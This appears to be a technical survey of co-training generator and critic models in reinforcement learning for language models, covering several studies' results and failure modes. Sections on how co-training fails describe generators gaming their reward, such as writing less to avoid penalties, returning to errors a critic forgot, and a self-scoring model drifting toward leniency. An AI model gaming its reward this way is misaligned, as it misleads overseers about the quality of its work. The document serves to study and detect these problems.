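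At three stages of training, Li and colleagues compared second attempts made with the co-trained critic's advice to second attempts made without it. On WebShop, the advice added 5.7 points early, 4.8 in the middle and 7.3 late. On SciWorld, it added 2.5, 3.2 and 3.4. Part of the increase came from the agent following the advice more often. It addressed the problem the critic had raised in about 75% of cases early on and at least 90% later. If ignored advice had no effect, each piece the agent followed added 7.7 points on WebShop both early and late. The critic's advice therefore held its value as the agent improved, even though the easiest corrections had already been made. The same measurement for the frozen critic would have shown whether its advice lost value.

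Updating both models cost 11% to 25% more training time than GRPO without a critic.

### When a judge model supplies the truth

Creative writing has no official score, and an improved second draft doesn't prove that the critique was good. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that a model revising its own answers gained about 1.0 point on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, without any critique. It gained only 0.6 with a critique written for a different answer, and 2.8 with a trained critic's critique of the answer it was revising. A reward based only on the final draft would therefore give critics credit for some improvement they had not caused.

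In this study, the critic's reward comes from a fixed judge, gpt-oss-120B, which reads the prompt, the first draft, the critique and the revision. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, the generator followed the critique, and the targeted aspect improved.

Training alternates between the critic and the generator for three rounds. The critic first trains with GRPO on 2,000 prompts while the generator stays fixed. The generator then trains with DPO on 2,000 pairs in which a judge preferred the revision to the first draft, without seeing the critique. This teaches the generator to write the better version on the first attempt.

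Kim and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter generator that scored 72.3 on WritingBench. Training the critic once and then the generator raised the score to 76.0, while three rounds of alternating between them raised it to 76.7. Although these two scores differ by only 0.7 points, human annotators preferred the alternating version on 36 of 50 prompts and the other version on 5.

The experiment doesn't show that the updated critic caused this gain. Without alternation, all 6,000 of the generator's training pairs came from the original generator, but with alternation the later pairs came from newer versions, which could help even if the critic stayed the same. A run that drew later pairs from the updated generators but kept the first-round critic would separate the two effects.

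Another experiment gives cleaner evidence that a critic should match its generator. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting model, each to advise a different generator, and then used each one to train Qwen3-8B. The critic matched to Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.6 points, while the critics matched to the smaller Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 2.8 and 2.3 points. The critics matched to weaker generators were still useful, but less so. A critic that falls behind its generator during training might become less useful in a similar way.

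Since the judge never changes, it can become the fixed critic in this loop. The generator and the trained critic both train towards its preferences, and flaws it overlooks can survive. Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120B chose the same best candidate out of four on 89.5% of prompts, so the rewards are not peculiar to one judge, but they could still reflect mistakes that both judges make.

### Expert answers and the value of a tie

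In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) use a fixed collection of expert answers as the ground truth during training, with no validator or judge. The critic earns reward for telling an expert's answer from the generator's, and the generator earns reward when the critic labels its answer as the expert's.

In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "generator". This becomes harder as the generator improves. If the two kinds of answers become indistinguishable, the critic can only guess, so each of the generator's answers gets a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and GRPO reinforces the ones that happened to get 1.

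To avoid this, Cai and colleagues began showing the critic the expert's answer and the generator's side by side, and allowed it to declare a tie. In the version that worked best on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, a tie gave the critic a reward of 0.55 and the generator 0.60. The critic received 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the critic is right with probability *p* when it picks the answer it thinks more likely to be the expert's. Its average reward for picking is *p*, so declaring a tie earns more whenever *p* is below 0.55. When the answers are indistinguishable, *p* is 0.5, and the critic should always declare a tie. The generator then gets a reward of 0.60 for every answer in the group, so all the advantages are zero and the random updates stop. The critic's tie reward has to be above 0.5 for this to work, but if it were 1, the critic would have no reason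 to pick an answer.

Training against the learned critic raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 44.2% to 57.5%. Training against an exact checker raised it to 66.2%, so the learned critic produced about 60% of the gain that the exact checker did. On Countdown, the arithmetic task, a smaller model reached 54.4% with the learned critic and 57.7% with the exact checker. The gap may be smaller there because Countdown answers are much easier to check than most mathematics.

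This critic learns to find differences from the expert's answers, which may not be errors. It can mark down a correct answer for its unusual style, or reward the generator for copying a mistake common among the experts. Side-by-side comparison also requires an expert answer to every training prompt, although the trained critic can compare two of the generator's own answers. When the critic chose among 16 of these answers in a knockout tournament, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.3% to 53.6%.

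### A refresh rule with an exact checker

Han and colleagues avoided the collapse seen with their fixed critic by refitting the critic on an exact program's verdicts. Each iteration has three parts:

1. The generator takes one step in the direction that raises the critic's predicted value.
2. The updated generator completes a batch of new answers, the program checks them, and the results go into a buffer that keeps only the most recent ones.
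3. The critic takes a few training steps on the buffer.

The rule also requires measuring the critic's AUC on the newest answers at regular intervals. The AUC is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. If the AUC is below a set minimum, the critic takes extra training steps. For example, a team might train the critic for two steps per iteration and check its AUC every ten iterations. If the AUC is below 0.9 at a check, the critic takes eight extra steps, for a total of ten in that iteration.

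This trigger is like the one for retraining at intervals, but it works within minutes because a program supplies the labels. Even with an AUC of 0.9, a critic may score 10% of the failures above every success and rank everything else perfectly. The generator's next steps will then favour those failures.

Updating more of the critic during the run can give worse results. When Han and colleagues updated the whole critic, final accuracy on Game24 was 49.3%, compared with 57.5% when they updated only its output layer. Both versions started from the same critic.

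They also trained two generators with differently built critics and swapped the critics at iteration 250. One critic predicted a value from each token, and the other made a single prediction from the average over all tokens. After the swap, each run moved to the level typical of its new critic. The generator that received the weaker critic lost accuracy, even though that critic was also continually refitted.

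### How co-training fails

**The critic lags behind the generator.** A critic trained from scratch has to learn the task before its verdicts are useful. RLAC's biographies got slightly worse at first for this reason, and Cai and colleagues' method needed more iterations on Countdown than training against an exact checker did. Later in training, the generator can improve faster than the critic. The generator's reward then rises while the reference judge's score stays flat, and fewer of the critic's objections are correct. Extra training steps for the critic help if it can still learn the new errors. If its accuracy on fresh outputs doesn't recover afterward, the critic is probably too small or lacks information it needs.

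**The critic finds a fault in every output.** When this happens, all outputs in a group get the same reward and the generator learns nothing. Suppose each objection has an independent 40% chance of exposing an error, and an output survives only if no objection exposes one. With four objections per output, 13% of outputs survive, and 75% of groups of ten contain at least one survivor. With sixteen objections, only 0.3% of groups do. Wu and colleagues warn that too many objections leave fewer usable training pairs, and they used four for biographies and two for code.

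A team should watch for a growing share of groups in which every output fails. An output with one small mistake also gets the same low reward as one with ten. If 18% of claims are wrong, independently of one another, a biography with ten claims has a 14% chance of containing no errors, and one with twenty has a 2% chance. The easiest way for the generator to increase its reward is then to write less, so a team should track how much each output contains as well as how accurate it is.

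When a critic forgets old errors, the generator can return to them. Cai and colleagues saw their generator cycle through a fixed set of strategies that the critic kept forgetting, as happens with adversarial image generators. To prevent this, they draw half of the critic's training examples from a replay buffer of all the generator's past answers. Removing the buffer lowered their smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4%, a larger drop than removing any other component they tested. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

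Cycling makes rewards swing back and forth. In poetry writing, both models' rewards oscillated, and so did the score on held-out prompts, although that score rose overall. Cai and colleagues note that swings in a subjective task might also mean that several styles are equally good. A more specific test for cycling is to run the current critic on outputs saved from earlier in the run. If it catches 80% of current errors but only 40% of those from step 100, which an earlier critic caught easily, the generator could return to the old errors and be caught less often.

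A replay buffer protects less well against errors that appeared only briefly. If an error was common only during the first 50 of 1,000 steps, those steps supply 5% of the buffer and 2.5% of the critic's training examples. Sampling old examples by error type instead of by step would keep such errors from becoming rare in the critic's training data.

*URPO* (2025) trains a single model to both write answers and score them, using GRPO for both roles. On some of the data, known answers or labelled preferences determine the reward. On open-ended prompts, the model scores its own answers. An update that makes the model more likely to write confident summaries can also make it more likely to score them highly. Its scores will then rise while the quality of its answers stays the same or falls.

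The labelled data limit this drift on tasks similar to those in the data. On RewardBench, the *URPO* model scored slightly higher than the separate reward model it replaced, but RewardBench is a fixed set of labelled comparisons and does not test the model on its own new answers.

Sharing a model between the generator and the critic is not harmful in itself. Cai and colleagues also use one model for both roles, and giving each role its own model lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, about one standard error. Their critic's reward depends on which answer the expert wrote, so the critic can't raise its reward by changing its preferences. In DeepSeekMath-V2, each new proof generator starts from the verifier's weights, and the later labels came from the system's own repeated checks, which are a weaker constraint on the verifier.

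To detect drift, a team can save a copy of the model early in training and have it score the current answers. If the current model gives them an average of 0.8 and the early copy gives 0.6, the standard has changed. The team then needs a reference judge to determine whether the current model has learned to recognize better work or has become more lenient.

### Whether co-training keeps pace

Co-trained critics usually produce better generators than fixed ones. The evidence covers biographies, code, simulated environments, writing and arithmetic puzzles, and the gap is largest where the generator follows the critic's gradients. But a higher task score doesn't show that the critic still catches as large a share of the generator's current errors. The score can rise because the generator trained on fresher data, because the critic learned the task for the first time, or because the critic still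 catches enough errors to be useful even though it misses a growing share.

None of these studies gives the critic's recall on current errors among its main results. Wu and colleagues come closest. Their critic raises an objection to every output, so

share of objections upheld = share of outputs with an error × recall

where recall is the chance that an objection to a faulty output exposes a real error. The figures for code lack the share of programs that were wrong. The fixed critic's decline from 42.3% to 33.9% would fit unchanged recall if the generator had come to write a fifth fewer wrong programs. On HumanEval its errors fell by only one in 14. If they fell by the same proportion on the training problems, the critic's recall fell by about 14%.

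The missing number matters less for biographies. At the end of the run, the average biography still contained four or five wrong claims, so nearly all of them had at least one error. The share of upheld objections is therefore close to the critic's recall on whole biographies, about 19% for the fixed critic and 40% for the co-trained one. This means the co-trained critic failed to expose an error in more than half of the faulty biographies. Its share of upheld objections also fell during the run, though more slowly than the fixed critic's. Some decline would be expected even if a critic's skill stayed constant, because the share of wrong claims fell from 38% to 18%, leaving fewer to find.

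The other studies measure something further from recall. Li and colleagues show that their critic's advice stayed useful, but the critic sees the official score before it writes, so it never has to detect failed attempts. Han and colleagues use an AUC check to test the critic on current outputs against exact verdicts, but as a control on training, not as a published measure of recall. Kim and colleagues measure the quality of the writing, and Cai and colleagues measure accuracy against the answers.

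A team that co-trains its own models can test how well the critic keeps up with the generator by saving both at the same steps. Suppose the step-100 critic catches 60% of the step-100 generator's errors. On the step-300 generator's errors, the step-100 critic catches 25% and the step-300 critic catches 45%. Updating the critic therefore reduced the drop in its catch rate from 35 points to 15. The reference judge that identifies errors for this test has to be different from the validator used to train the critic.
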